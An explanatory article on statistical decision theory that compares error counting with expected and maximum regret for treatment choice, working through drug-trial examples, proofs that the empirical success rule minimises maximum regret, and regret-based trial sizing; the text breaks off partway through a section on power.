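# Near-optimality and regret: judging decision rules by how often and how much they err

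## Decision rules, random data and two ways of scoring mistakes

In statistics, a decision rule is a plan for which option to choose given each possible sample of data. Doctors use such rules to interpret clinical trials, and companies use them to test two versions of a web page on their users. Because samples vary by chance, any rule will sometimes pick the worse option. Statisticians have two main ways of scoring these mistakes. They can count how often a rule goes wrong, or they can multiply the chance of each mistake by the size of the resulting loss to get the expected regret. A rule is near-optimal if its expected regret is small in every situation that the decision maker thinks possible. The two scores can rank the same pair of rules in opposite orders, in which case the choice of score affects which drug patients get or how many people an experiment enrols.

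### A choice between two drugs

Suppose a health service must pick one of two drugs for everyone with a certain infection. Doctors know from long use that the standard drug cures 50% of patients. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that they know the new drug's cure rate is either 60% or 49%, but not which.

A *state of nature* is one possible version of the unknown facts. In state 1, the standard drug cures 50% of patients and the new one 60%; in state 2, the rates are 50% and 49%. The *state space* is the set of all states the decision maker regards as possible. Here it has only two states, but a health service that knew nothing about either drug would have to include every pair of cure rates between 0 and 100%. *Welfare* is whatever the decision maker wants to be high, usually the average outcome in the population treated. Here it is the share of patients cured, so the new drug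 yields a welfare of 0.60 in state 1 and 0.49 in state 2.

To learn more, the service gives the new drug to 133 patients and counts the cures, and this count is the sample. A decision rule fixes in advance which counts lead to which drug. For example, the service might adopt the new drug if it cures at least 73 patients and otherwise keep the standard one. Under the *empirical success rule*, the service chooses the option with the best average outcome in the sample, regardless of statistical significance, so 67 cures, just over half, are enough. Under a *significance rule*, it keeps the standard drug unless the new one does better by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce.

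The statistician Abraham Wald founded statistical decision theory with work published in 1939 and 1950. He proposed judging a rule before anyone has seen the data, by its average performance over all the samples that might be drawn, so that one lucky result doesn't make a rule count as good.

### Counting errors

The usual way of counting mistakes comes from the theory of hypothesis testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out in 1928 and 1933. The theory treats the two options unequally. The *null hypothesis* is that the new drug is no better than the standard one. A *Type I error* is adopting the new drug when the null hypothesis is true, and a *Type II error* is keeping the standard drug when the new one is better. The *size* of a test is its largest probability of a Type I error over all states where the null hypothesis is true. In a state where the new drug is better, the test's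 *power* is one minus the probability of a Type II error.

A statistician in this tradition first caps the size and then looks for high power among the tests within that cap. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, quote an international guideline for drug trials that gives the conventional figures as 5% or less for a Type I error and 10% to 20% for a Type II error.

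Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, observes that any rule for picking one of two options is a test in this sense, because it divides the possible samples into those that lead to one option and those that lead to the other. The two approaches agree on which tests are worth considering. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, when there are only two states and the probability of a Type I error is given, no test has a lower probability of a Type II error than a likelihood-ratio test. Manski and Tetenov show that a decision maker who cares about average welfare can also discard all other tests, since a lower chance of error in a state always means higher average welfare in that state. Under a likelihood-ratio test, the service adopts the new drug when the ratio of the data's probability in state 1 to their probability in state 2 is high enough. That ratio rises with the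 number of cures, so the rules worth considering all have the form "adopt the new drug if it cures at least *k* patients", and the two approaches disagree only about *k*.

### Weighing errors by what they cost

The *error magnitude* in a given state is the welfare lost by having an inferior option instead of the best one. In the drug example it is 0.10 in state 1, where the service would be passing up a clearly better drug, and 0.01 in state 2. The *expected regret* of a rule in a given state is the probability of error times the error magnitude. With more than two options, it is the sum of these products over all the inferior ones. Write δ for the rule, *s* for the state, *w*(*i*, *s*) for the welfare that option *i* yields and *w*\*(*s*) for the welfare of the best option:

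$$R(\delta,s)=\sum_i \Pr\nolimits_s(\delta \text{ picks } i)\,\bigl[w^*(s)-w(i,s)\bigr]$$

The best option adds nothing to the sum, because its bracket is zero. Since nobody knows the true state, a last step looks across the whole state space *S* for the place where the rule does worst. This gives the *maximum regret*:

$$MR(\delta)=\max_{s\in S}R(\delta,s)$$

The *minimax-regret rule* is the rule with the smallest attainable maximum regret. A rule is *ε-optimal* if its maximum regret is at most ε. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, express the same condition in terms of welfare, requiring the rule's average welfare to be within ε of the best treatment's welfare in every state. Ideally ε would be zero, but in general no rule based on a finite sample can achieve this. In any state where two treatments differ in welfare by ε or less, even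 a rule that always picked the worse one would have regret of at most ε. So ε is the largest welfare difference the decision maker is prepared to neglect.

Near-optimality means closeness to always choosing the best option, but maximum regret measures it, so a lower number is better. Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, report a near-optimality of 0.012 for one rule and 0.071 for another, so the first rule is better. Regret is a difference in welfare, not an emotion. Leonard Savage, who introduced the criterion, disliked the name. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he called the word "charged with emotion" and warned that readers might think the decision maker always finds out how much was lost by a mistake. Decision makers often don't find out. For example, a health service that keeps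 the standard drug never sees how its patients would have fared on the other.

Suppose two rules are available for the drug choice. Rule P errs 10% of the time in both states. Rule Q errs 4% of the time in state 1 and 40% in state 2.

| | State 1 (an error costs 0.10) | State 2 (an error costs 0.01) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability, rule P | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Error probability, rule Q | 4% | 40% | 40% |
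| Expected regret, rule P | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Expected regret, rule Q | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

P is the better rule by worst-case error probability (10% against 40% for Q), but Q is better by maximum regret (0.004 against 0.010 for P). For every 1,000 patients treated, using P means ten fewer cures on average in state 1, while using Q means four fewer in either state. Q errs often, but mostly when the two drugs are almost equally effective.

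Ordinary trials produce error rates like these. With 133 patients and a cut-off of 73 cures, the service errs about 10% of the time in each state, which is rule P. It would get close to the error rates of rule Q with only 82 patients, by adopting the new drug after 42 cures or more. If it keeps all 133 patients and moves the cut-off, binomial probabilities give these results:

| Cures needed out of 133 | Error probability, state 1 | Error probability, state 2 | Maximum regret |
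|---|---|---|---|
| 76 (significance rule, Type I error capped at 5%) | 22% | 4% | 0.022 |
| 73 (rule P) | 10% | 10% | 0.010 |
| 69 (lowest maximum regret) | 2% | 28% | 0.003 |
| 67 (empirical success rule) | 1% | 41% | 0.004 |

Lowering the cut-off reduces regret in state 1 and increases it in state 2. Maximum regret is smallest about where the two are equal, at a cut-off of 69 cures. The significance rule's maximum regret is nearly eight times as large, although it is the only one of the four rules that meets the 5% convention.

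Two rules can also have the same maximum error probability but very different maximum regret. Manski imagines a form of cancer that patients survive for an average of one year with the standard treatment, and for either a third of a year or five years with a new one. A conventional test has a 5% chance of a Type I error and a 20% chance of a Type II error. Its regret is 1/30 of a year if the new treatment is worse (0.05 times the two-thirds of a year lost) and 4/5 of a year if it is better (0.20 times the four years lost). Swapping the two error probabilities changes these regrets to 2/15 and 1/5 of a year. The maximum error probability is still 20%, but maximum regret falls from 4/5 of a year to 1/5. Manski chose the stakes to make the point, and a new treatment with a small possible benefit and a large possible harm would favour the conventional test. Because the better choice of error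 rates depends on the stakes, this strengthens the case against fixing those rates before considering the stakes.

If the new drug's cure rate can take any value, the drug may be better than the standard one by an arbitrarily small amount. As that advantage shrinks towards zero, the probability of a Type II error rises towards one minus the size of the test, or 95% for a test of size 5%. This happens at any sample size, so the worst error probability over the whole state space is almost useless to a decision maker. Hypothesis testers therefore leave out the states near a tie and require power only against differences above some minimum.

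Regret needs no such exclusion. Errors are likely but nearly harmless when the drugs are close to tied, and very harmful but rare when one drug is far better, so regret peaks somewhere in between, at a point that depends on the rule and the sample size. To find the peak, analysts usually lay a fine grid over the state space, simulate many samples at each point, and record how often the rule picks the inferior option. This is manageable for one given rule, but searching all conceivable rules for the one with the lowest peak is much harder, and Manski doubts that a general method will arrive soon.

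### From Wald to near-optimality

According to Savage, statisticians before Wald almost always saw their problems as deciding what to say rather than what to do. Counting errors suits that outlook fairly well, because a false assertion is a failure whether it is off by a little or a lot. When an analysis leads to an action, the consequences of that action also matter.

In Wald's procedure, the decision maker first lists the possible states, then discards every *inadmissible* rule (one for which another rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one), and finally applies some criterion to choose among the rest. For decision makers who have no probabilities for the states, Wald suggested guarding against the worst case. In terms of welfare, this is the *maximin criterion*, which selects the rule whose lowest expected welfare across the states is highest.

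Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and called this criterion "ultrapessimistic". In the drug example, always keeping the standard drug gives a welfare of exactly 0.50 in both states. Any rule that sometimes leads the service to adopt the new drug gives slightly less than 0.50 in state 2. Under maximin, the service therefore keeps the standard drug even if all 133 patients recover on the new one, and in state 1 it loses 0.10 by doing so. The same thing happens whenever the decision maker knows what the status quo yields and cannot rule out that the alternative is worse. Savage gave the example of a person with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder lowers utility by one unit, a fall lowers it by ten, and using a sound ladder raises it by one. Under maximin the person throws the ladder away, however many tests suggest that it is sound.

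To fix this, Savage kept the worst-case reasoning but applied it to regret. In state 1, never adopting the new drug has a regret of 0.10, ten times that of rule P, and the trial results matter again. With three or more states, however, a minimax-regret rule also ignores the results of some experiments. Savage wrote that Wald had more than foreshadowed minimax regret, while Wald in conversation called it Savage's invention.

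The *Bayes criterion* instead weights the states by a prior probability distribution and selects the rule with the highest average welfare. That rule also has the lowest average regret, called *Bayes regret*. Of the two rules above, Q has the lower Bayes regret if the decision maker gives state 1 a probability above one third, and P does if the probability is below one third. Manski does not object to this criterion for people who hold a credible prior, but he thinks many people do not, and he points to the long dispute among Bayesians over how to choose one.

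Apart from its Bayesian branch, statistical decision theory had largely stalled by the 1970s. Manski suggests that statisticians had lost interest in decisions as the purpose of their work, and that Wald's ideas were hard to compute with. Manski himself brought regret to treatment choice. His paper *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004) studied a planner who must assign treatments to a population using data from a randomized experiment and wants to minimize maximum regret. He and the economist Aleksey Tetenov later made ε-optimality a principle for designing trials, and they adopted "near-optimality" as the plain name for what maximum regret measures.

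Clinical practice has changed little in response. In July 2026, Manski's *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* still described hypothesis testing as routine in medical research and entrenched in American drug approval. Manski repeated two old complaints, that the theory gives no reason to tolerate Type II errors more readily than Type I errors and that it ignores how much patients lose when an error occurs.

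A weakness of maximum regret is that it ignores how plausible each state is, and Savage never regarded the minimax-regret rule as more than a useful rule of thumb. In the 1950s, almost anyone would have thought it a bad idea to bet at even money that car makers would abandon the internal combustion engine by 1970, but a person who followed the rule would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet. Savage found the rule persuasive mainly where the maximum regret is small, because a person can then answer any critic that the expected loss cannot exceed that small amount, whatever the true state. Maximum regret is often small when data are cheap and plentiful, and the term near-optimality describes decision rules whose maximum regret is small.

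The statistician Herman Chernoff raised a different objection. Regret in each state is measured against the best option available, so adding an option can change the ranking of the existing ones. Savage compared this to a customer who buys a duck instead of a chicken because he hears that the butcher also has geese. He granted that a criterion with this property cannot be said to identify the best act. The problem is smaller when comparing decision rules. Adding a rule does not change how the existing rules rank by maximum regret as long as the list of treatments stays the same, but adding a treatment can.

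## One noisy estimate and two options: the full calculation

The drug example allowed only two states of nature. Usually the difference between two options could take any value, and the decision maker has only an estimate of it, with a known margin of error. This problem can be solved exactly with little more than a table of the normal distribution, and it approximates many trials that compare two averages well.

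Suppose a trial compares a new blood-pressure drug with the standard one, and welfare is the average fall in patients' blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The effect θ is how much further the new drug lowers pressure than the standard one, and is negative if the new drug is worse. Each value of θ is a state. Each drug goes to 50 patients, and results within each group have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. The difference between the two averages, *X*, is an unbiased estimate of θ, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the trial. Its standard error *s*, the standard deviation of *X* over those repetitions, is 10 × √(2/50) = 2 mmHg. Suppose also that *X* follows a normal distribution and that the decision maker knows *s*.

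The rules to compare have the form "adopt the new drug if *X* exceeds *c* times *s*". Setting *c* = 0 gives the empirical success rule, and *c* = 1.645 gives a one-sided 5% test. A two-sided 5% test has *c* = 1.96, if the decision maker adopts the new drug only when the difference is significant and favours the new drug.

Rules of any other form do no better, as the statisticians Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin proved in 1956. The economists Hirano and Porter (2006) give a short proof in *Asymptotics for Statistical Treatment Rules*. For any other rule, there is a *c* at which the threshold rule adopts the new drug equally often when θ is zero. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the threshold rule with that *c* adopts at least as often as the other rule at every positive θ, and at most as often at every negative θ. It therefore errs no more often than the other rule in any state.

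### Regret on either side of zero

Write Φ(*z*) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The decision maker adopts the new drug with probability Φ(θ/*s* − *c*). If θ is positive, the error is to keep the standard drug, which has probability Φ(*c* − θ/*s*) and costs θ. If θ is negative, the error is to adopt the new drug, which has probability Φ(−*c* − |θ|/*s*) and costs |θ|. Expected regret is the product in each case:

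$$R(c,\theta)=\begin{cases}\theta\;\Phi\!\left(c-\dfrac{\theta}{s}\right) & \text{if }\theta>0\\[2ex] |\theta|\;\Phi\!\left(-c-\dfrac{|\theta|}{s}\right) & \text{if }\theta<0\end{cases}$$

In *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, Tetenov (2012) calls the loss from adopting a worse drug Type I regret and the loss from missing a better one Type II regret. The table gives both as multiples of *s*.

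| True effect θ | Empirical success rule: error probability | Empirical success rule: regret | One-sided 5% test: error probability | One-sided 5% test: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −*s* | 16% | 0.159 | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| −0.5*s* | 31% | 0.154 | 1.6% | 0.008 |
| 0.1*s* | 46% | 0.046 | 94% | 0.094 |
| 0.5*s* | 31% | 0.154 | 87% | 0.437 |
| *s* | 16% | 0.159 | 74% | 0.740 |
| 1.5*s* | 7% | 0.100 | 56% | 0.836 |
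| 2*s* | 2% | 0.046 | 36% | 0.723 |
| 3*s* | 0.1% | 0.004 | 9% | 0.263 |
| 4*s* | 0.003% | 0.0001 | 0.9% | 0.037 |

Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024) simulated one of these states 10,000 times in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, with θ and *s* both equal to 1. They found that the empirical success rule had a mean regret of 0.1587.

On each side of zero, regret peaks at an intermediate effect. As θ moves away from zero, the loss from an error grows in proportion to the size of θ, while the probability of an error hardly changes at first and then drops very steeply. Regret therefore rises at first, then falls because the tail of a normal distribution thins out much faster than the loss grows.

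To find the peak, write θ = *ts*, so that regret for positive θ is *s* times *t*Φ(*c* − *t*). Setting the derivative with respect to *t* to zero gives

$$\Phi(c-t)=t\,\varphi(c-t)$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve. At this point, a slightly larger effect raises the cost of an error by the same percentage as it lowers the error's probability. The equation has no neat solution, but a computer solves it at once:

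| Rule | True effect at the peak | Error probability there | Maximum regret | Maximum regret in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical success rule | 0.75*s* | 0.23 | 0.170*s* | 0.34 mmHg |
| One-sided 5% test | 1.46*s* | 0.57 | 0.837*s* | 1.67 mmHg |
| Two-sided 5% test | 1.64*s* | 0.62 | 1.026*s* | 2.05 mmHg |

The empirical success rule's regret curve is symmetric, so it has an equal peak at −0.75*s*. For the two tests, the peaks on the negative side are only 0.008*s* and 0.004*s*, so the positive side determines maximum regret.

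The blood-pressure trial is well designed by ordinary standards, with 80% power to detect an effect of 5 mmHg in a one-sided 5% test. But regret is highest at a smaller effect, 2.9 mmHg, which the trial misses more often than not. A power calculation for 5 mmHg does not show this because it covers only one effect size, chosen in advance.

### Twenty-four times the data

Maximum regret is a fixed multiple of *s*, and *s* is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so halving the maximum regret of any of these rules takes four times the data. The one-sided test has 4.92 times the maximum regret of the empirical success rule, so it needs 4.92² ≈ 24 times as many patients to match it. The two-sided test has 6.04 times the maximum regret, so it needs 6.04² ≈ 36 times as many. In the example, the empirical success rule has a maximum regret of 0.34 mmHg with 100 patients.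 The one-sided test needs about 2,400 patients to reach that level, and the two-sided test about 3,600.

These ratios depend only on the thresholds, and they also work well for outcomes that are not normal. For a trial that counts successes in two arms of 145 patients, Manski reports a maximum regret of 0.01 for the empirical success rule and 0.05 for a one-sided 5% test. In the normal model, *s* is about 0.059 when half the patients in each arm succeed, which gives maximum regrets of 0.010 and 0.049.

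The comparison also works in reverse. With the empirical success rule, a trial could use about one twenty-fourth as many patients, four instead of 100, with two on each drug. Its standard error would be 10 mmHg and its maximum regret 1.70 mmHg, almost the same as that of the test with 100 patients. Few doctors would accept this trade, partly because the two designs lead to different mistakes. With four patients and the empirical success rule, regret is as high for a drug that raises blood pressure by 7.5 mmHg as for one that lowers it by 7.5 mmHg. With 100 patients and the test, regret from adopting a harmful drug never exceeds 0.02 mmHg, and nearly all the risk is of missing a good one. Maximum regret doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only the worst case for each design.

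### Why the worst error probability does not improve

Suppose the decision maker instead judged rules by their highest error probability. As θ falls towards zero from above, the error probability rises towards Φ(*c*). As θ rises towards zero from below, it approaches 1 − Φ(*c*). These limits sum to one, so the larger is at least one half for every threshold and equals one half only at *c* = 0. The larger limit is the 95% mentioned earlier for the one-sided test and 97.5% for the two-sided test.

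As the amount of data grows, maximum regret shrinks because errors remain common only at smaller and smaller effects. The worst error probability does not shrink, because the standard error appears in neither limit.

A doctor who ignores the data and tosses a fair coin errs half the time in every state, so the coin has the same worst error probability as the empirical success rule. The coin's regret is |θ|/2, which has no upper limit if θ has none. The rule that always keeps the standard drug has a worst error probability of 100%, slightly above that of the two-sided test.

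No rule can have the lowest error probability in every state either. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025) point out in *MUSE*, a paper on experiments with several treatments, that always picking the same option gives zero error whenever that option is the better one, so a rule that was best in every state would never err. They instead take the worst error probability over a chosen set of effects. If that set leaves out everything within some distance *d* of zero, the worst error probability of the empirical success rule is Φ(−*d*/*s*), which falls with more data. The difficulty is choosing *d*. In the example, the worst error probability is 0.6% if the decision maker ignores effects smaller than 5 mmHg and 31% if the limit is 1 mmHg.

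Counting errors does not lead to a significance threshold in this problem if the decision maker minds both kinds of error equally. Hirano and Porter show that when every error carries the same loss, whatever the size of the effect, the threshold with the smallest worst-case loss is again zero.

### Neither rule is better everywhere

Raising *c* makes adoption less likely in every state, which lowers regret at every negative θ and raises it at every positive θ. The test and the empirical success rule are therefore both admissible, and choosing between them requires a criterion or beliefs about θ.

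Compared with the empirical success rule, the one-sided test lowers regret by at most 0.16*s*, when the new drug is moderately worse, but raises it by as much as 0.74*s* when the new drug is moderately better. Judged by Bayes regret, someone who thinks that θ is either −*s* or +*s* should prefer the test only if the probability that the new drug is worse exceeds 79%.

A fuller prior leads to a similar answer. Say the decision maker's beliefs about θ follow a normal distribution with mean −*m* and variance *v*, where a positive *m* means a sceptical attitude to new drugs. After the trial, the expected value of θ is a weighted average of −*m* and *X*, with weights in proportion to 1/*v* and 1/*s*². It is positive, and adoption is the better choice, if

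$$X>\frac{m\,s^2}{v}$$

With *m* = 1 mmHg and a prior standard deviation of 3 mmHg, the decision maker should adopt the new drug if the estimate exceeds 0.44 mmHg. The one-sided test requires 3.3 mmHg. To require that much with the same standard deviation, the decision maker would have to expect the new drug to be 7.4 mmHg worse than the old one, and so give it less than a 1% chance of being better. A sceptical Bayesian's threshold is proportional to *s*², while a significance test's is proportional to *s*, so no single prior of this kind justifies a 5% test at all sample sizes.

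This calculation still treats a unit of harm and a unit of missed benefit as equally bad. People who think harm is worse can defend a higher threshold, and Tetenov worked out the best threshold for any weighting of the two.

### A proof that no rule has a lower maximum regret

The empirical success rule has the smallest maximum regret of any threshold rule. Its regret has two equally high peaks, one at a positive θ and one at a negative θ. Raising *c* increases regret at every positive θ, including the peak, and lowering *c* does the same at every negative θ. This is enough to show that no rule has a smaller maximum regret, because by Karlin and Rubin's theorem only threshold rules need to be considered here. A second proof covers all rules directly, including those that toss coins, without using the theorem.

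Let δ(*x*) be the probability that a rule leads to adoption when the estimate is *x*. Consider only two states, θ = +*a* and θ = −*a*, where *a* = 0.75*s* is the position of the peaks, and give each a prior probability of one half. An error costs *a* in both states. Writing *f* for the density of the estimate in each state, the Bayes regret of the rule is

$$\frac{a}{2}\Bigl[\Pr\nolimits_{+a}(\text{keep})+\Pr\nolimits_{-a}(\text{adopt})\Bigr]=\frac{a}{2}\Bigl[1-\int\delta(x)\,\bigl\{f_{+a}(x)-f_{-a}(x)\bigr\}\,dx\Bigr]$$

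To minimize this, a rule must lead to adoption wherever the difference in the curly brackets is positive and to rejection wherever it is negative. The ratio of the two densities is exp(2*ax*/*s*²), which exceeds one exactly when *x* is above zero. So the best rule against this prior is to adopt when the estimate is positive, which is the empirical success rule. It errs with probability 0.23 in both states, so its Bayes regret is 0.75*s* × 0.23, or 0.170*s*.

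A maximum can never be lower than an average. For any rule δ at all, then,

$$\max_\theta R(\delta,\theta)\;\ge\;\tfrac12R(\delta,+a)+\tfrac12R(\delta,-a)\;\ge\;0.170\,s$$

The empirical success rule has a maximum regret of exactly 0.170*s* over all values of θ, so it is the minimax-regret rule, meaning that no rule has a lower maximum. Any other minimax-regret rule can differ from it only when the estimate is exactly zero, because a rule that differs anywhere else has a strictly higher average regret over the two states.

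The proof works because the empirical success rule has its highest regret at the two chosen states. Any other symmetric pair would also give a valid lower limit, but it would be too low to match the rule's maximum regret of 0.170*s*. In *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, Stoye (2007) describes proofs of this type as a game between the decision maker and a fictitious opponent called Nature, who wins whatever the decision maker loses in regret. Picking either of the two states is Nature's best reply to the empirical success rule, and that rule is the decision maker's best reply when Nature picks between the states by tossing a coin. The game is then in equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing.

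### Results for other kinds of data

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) cites Canner (1970), Stoye (2009) and Tetenov (2012) for problems in which the minimax-regret rule is essentially unique and involves no coin tossing, except perhaps in ties. These problems all have *point identification*, meaning that unlimited data would reveal the true effect.

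Tetenov studied the case where the decision maker already knows how the standard treatment performs and samples only the new one. He found exact solutions for normal outcomes, success-or-failure outcomes, and outcomes within known limits. With equal weights on the two kinds of regret, the solution for normal outcomes is again the zero threshold. For success-or-failure outcomes, it is a minimum number of successes, as in the drug example with 133 patients.

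Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, solved the problem exactly for two treatments with unknown success rates. If the arms are equal in size, the minimax-regret rule is the empirical success rule, with a coin toss to settle ties. If a coin toss assigns each patient to an arm, the arms can end up unequal, and the decision maker instead adds the successes of the new treatment to the failures of the old one, subtracts the failures of the new and the successes of the old, and adopts the new treatment if the total is positive. Suppose the new treatment succeeds in 7 of 10 patients and the old one in 3 of 4. The old treatment has the better average, 75% against 70%, but three successes in four patients are weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. The total is 7 + 1 − 3 − 3 = 2, so the decision maker adopts the new one. Stoye found that the empirical success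 rule is close to the minimax-regret rule in many cases but differs markedly for small samples and some designs.

The result for equal arms also extends to outcomes anywhere between 0 and 1, using a method from the economist Karl Schlag. The analyst randomly converts each outcome to a success or a failure, so that an outcome of 0.7 becomes a success with probability 0.7, and then applies the rule for successes and failures. The added noise does not raise the maximum regret, because in the worst states every outcome is already 0 or 1. For the plain empirical success rule, Manski and Tetenov proved that with two equal arms of *n* patients and outcomes that span a range of *M*, maximum regret is at most 0.43*M*/√*n*. This bound needs no normal approximation, but it is rather loose, at about three and a half times the normal model's figure of 0.12*M*/√*n*.

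For large samples, Hirano and Porter (2009), in the published version of their paper, showed that the normal model is the limit of a very wide class of problems. They had to choose the limit with care. At any fixed effect other than zero, every sensible rule finds the better option in the end, so a comparison at that effect shows nothing about which rule is best. They therefore let the effect shrink as the sample grows, as θ = *h*/√*n* for a fixed number *h*, which keeps the choice equally hard at every sample size, and they multiply regret by √*n* so that it doesn't vanish. If *s* = σ/√*n* is the smallest standard error that the model allows in large samples, then for any sequence of rules δₙ that settles down to a limit,

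$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;\sup_h\;\sqrt n\;R\!\left(\delta_n,\tfrac{h}{\sqrt n}\right)\;\ge\;0.170\,\sigma$$

and the rule "adopt if the estimate is positive" reaches this bound. The data may come from an experiment or from observation, and outcomes may have almost any distribution. The conditions are point identification, a model that varies smoothly with its parameters, and an *efficient* estimate, one whose standard error is as small as the model allows in large samples. A noisier estimate with the same zero threshold has higher regret.

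The theorem does not specify how large a sample must be. It also covers only the worst case among effects close to zero, and Hirano and Porter warn that a rule that is best in this local sense need not be the limit of rules that are best over the whole state space. Manski regards such results as suggestive and wants calculations for the sample at hand. Stoye's exact results and the figures for 145 patients per arm are such calculations, and they agree well with the theorem for trials with equal arms.

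### Where the result breaks down

The calculation assumes that welfare is an average. If the decision maker cares about the median outcome instead, maximum regret can fail to distinguish good rules from useless ones. In one case in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026), the standard treatment has a median outcome of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The empirical success rule then has a maximum regret of 0.5, and so do three rules that ignore the data: always adopting, never adopting and tossing a coin.

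Trouble also arises when the decision maker wants a separate choice for each type of patient. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026), a review of this literature, describes Stoye's proof that if the effect can differ between types in any way, the minimax-regret rule uses only the data on patients of exactly the same type. If types are defined by exact body weight, no two patients match, so the rule has no data to use and amounts to a coin toss for every patient. This is a new form of Savage's complaint about ignored experiments. The cause here is the state space, which includes worlds in which a drug helps people who weigh 70.1 kg and harms those who weigh 70.2 kg. In a later paper, Stoye limited how much outcomes can differ between types and showed that pooling their data can then be best.

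The assumption that the estimate is unbiased is perhaps the least likely to hold in practice, because trial volunteers may respond differently from the patients who will later take the drug. Suppose the effect in the trial population can differ from θ by up to *b* in either direction. Stoye showed that the empirical success rule remains the minimax-regret rule as long as *b* is at most √(π/2) × *s*, or about 1.25*s*. For larger *b*, the minimax-regret rule requires some randomization. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that when this kind of uncertainty is severe enough, infinitely many rules achieve the lowest possible maximum regret, and all of them randomize after at least some results.

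Since *s* falls as the sample grows and *b* does not, every trial with a possible bias reaches that point if it enrolls enough patients. After that, maximum regret stays at *b*/2 however many more join. If the bias in the blood-pressure trial could be as large as 1 mmHg, the empirical success rule would have a maximum regret of 0.62 mmHg with 100 patients, compared with 0.34 mmHg without bias. Maximum regret would reach its minimum of 0.5 mmHg at about 630 patients.

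## How many patients a trial needs: binary outcomes and the MSLT-II melanoma trial

Trial designers usually choose a sample size that gives a test enough power against one particular effect. In *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice* (2016), Manski and Tetenov proposed instead that the designer choose a tolerance ε and enrol just enough patients to make an ε-optimal rule possible. This often leads to much smaller trials. The melanoma trial discussed below had 1,939 patients, and Manski and Tetenov calculate that 488 would have been enough.

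### One patient on each treatment

Suppose each patient either recovers or does not, so that welfare is the recovery rate. One patient gets the standard treatment and another gets the new one. Under the empirical success rule, if only one of them recovers, the doctors choose that patient's treatment for everyone else. If both recover or neither does, they toss a coin.

Write *p* for the recovery rate of the better treatment, *q* for that of the worse one, and *d* for *p* − *q*. The doctors choose wrongly if only the patient on the worse treatment recovers, and in half of the ties:

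$$q(1-p)+\tfrac12\bigl[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\bigr]=\frac{1-d}{2}$$

Regret is therefore *d*(1 − *d*)/2, which peaks at 0.125 when *d* = ½. Doctors who tossed a coin without running any trial would have a regret of *d*/2, which can be as high as 0.5, so a trial with two patients cuts the maximum regret by three quarters. Under a 5% significance test, no result from two patients could be significant, so the doctors would always keep the standard treatment and their regret could be as high as 1.

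Any ε of 0.125 or more thus requires only one patient per arm. Manski and Tetenov suggest that designers might set ε equal to the smallest difference that matters in clinical practice, which they already need for a power calculation. They cite Materson and colleagues, who compared drugs for high blood pressure in 1993 and put this difference at 15 percentage points in the share of patients reaching a target pressure. With ε set to 0.15, a trial comparing two such drugs would need only two patients, which few people would accept. If one drug works for 75% of patients and the other for 25%, the doctors pick the worse one a quarter of the time. Their regret is below 0.15, but someone who thinks 15 points important may well object to a 25% risk of losing 50 points.

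### Exact sizes and a bound for any outcome

For larger trials, a computer has to search over all pairs of recovery rates. Manski and Tetenov did this for two arms of equal size and found the smallest number of patients per arm that brings maximum regret down to ε:

| ε | Empirical success rule | One-sided 5% test | One-sided 1% test | Hoeffding bound (empirical success rule, any bounded outcome) |
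|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 | 1,840 |
| 0.03 | 17 | 382 | 879 | 205 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 310 | 74 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 33 | 79 | 19 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 35 | 9 |

At the tightest tolerance, the 5% test needs 24 times as many patients as the empirical success rule, the ratio the normal model predicts. A 1% test needs more than twice as many patients as the 5% test.

The last column comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It applies to any outcome within known limits, such as a quality-of-life score. If outcomes span a range *M* and the true averages differ by *d*, the two sample averages come out in the wrong order with probability at most exp(−*nd*²/*M*²), where *n* is the number of patients per arm. Multiplying by *d* gives the 0.43*M*/√*n* bound from the previous section:

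$$R\;\le\;d\,e^{-nd^2/M^2}\;\le\;\frac{M}{\sqrt{2en}}\;\approx\;\frac{0.43\,M}{\sqrt n}$$

The middle expression is largest at *d* = *M*/√(2*n*), which gives the expression to its right. The rule is therefore certain to be ε-optimal if

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2e}\left(\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\approx 0.184\left(\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

These sample sizes are 9 to 13 times the exact ones for binary outcomes because the inequality overstates how often errors occur. At the treatment effect where the bound on regret is largest, the inequality allows for an error probability of 61%, while the normal model gives about 16%. A sharper inequality that Bentkus proved in 2004 lowers the bound by up to 23.5%. Schlag's method of converting outcomes to successes and failures extends the exact sizes to any outcome within known limits, if ε is measured as a fraction of the range.

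### Why power does not determine maximum regret

Suppose a designer wants 80% power to detect a difference of 10 percentage points with a one-sided 5% test. The required sample is largest when the recovery rates are 45% and 55%, for which the standard formula gives 309 patients per arm. At that difference the doctors choose the worse treatment 20% of the time, which lowers the chance of recovery by 0.10, so expected regret is 0.02. But as in the blood-pressure trial, expected regret is highest at a smaller difference. Here it peaks at 0.0338 when the difference is about 6 points.

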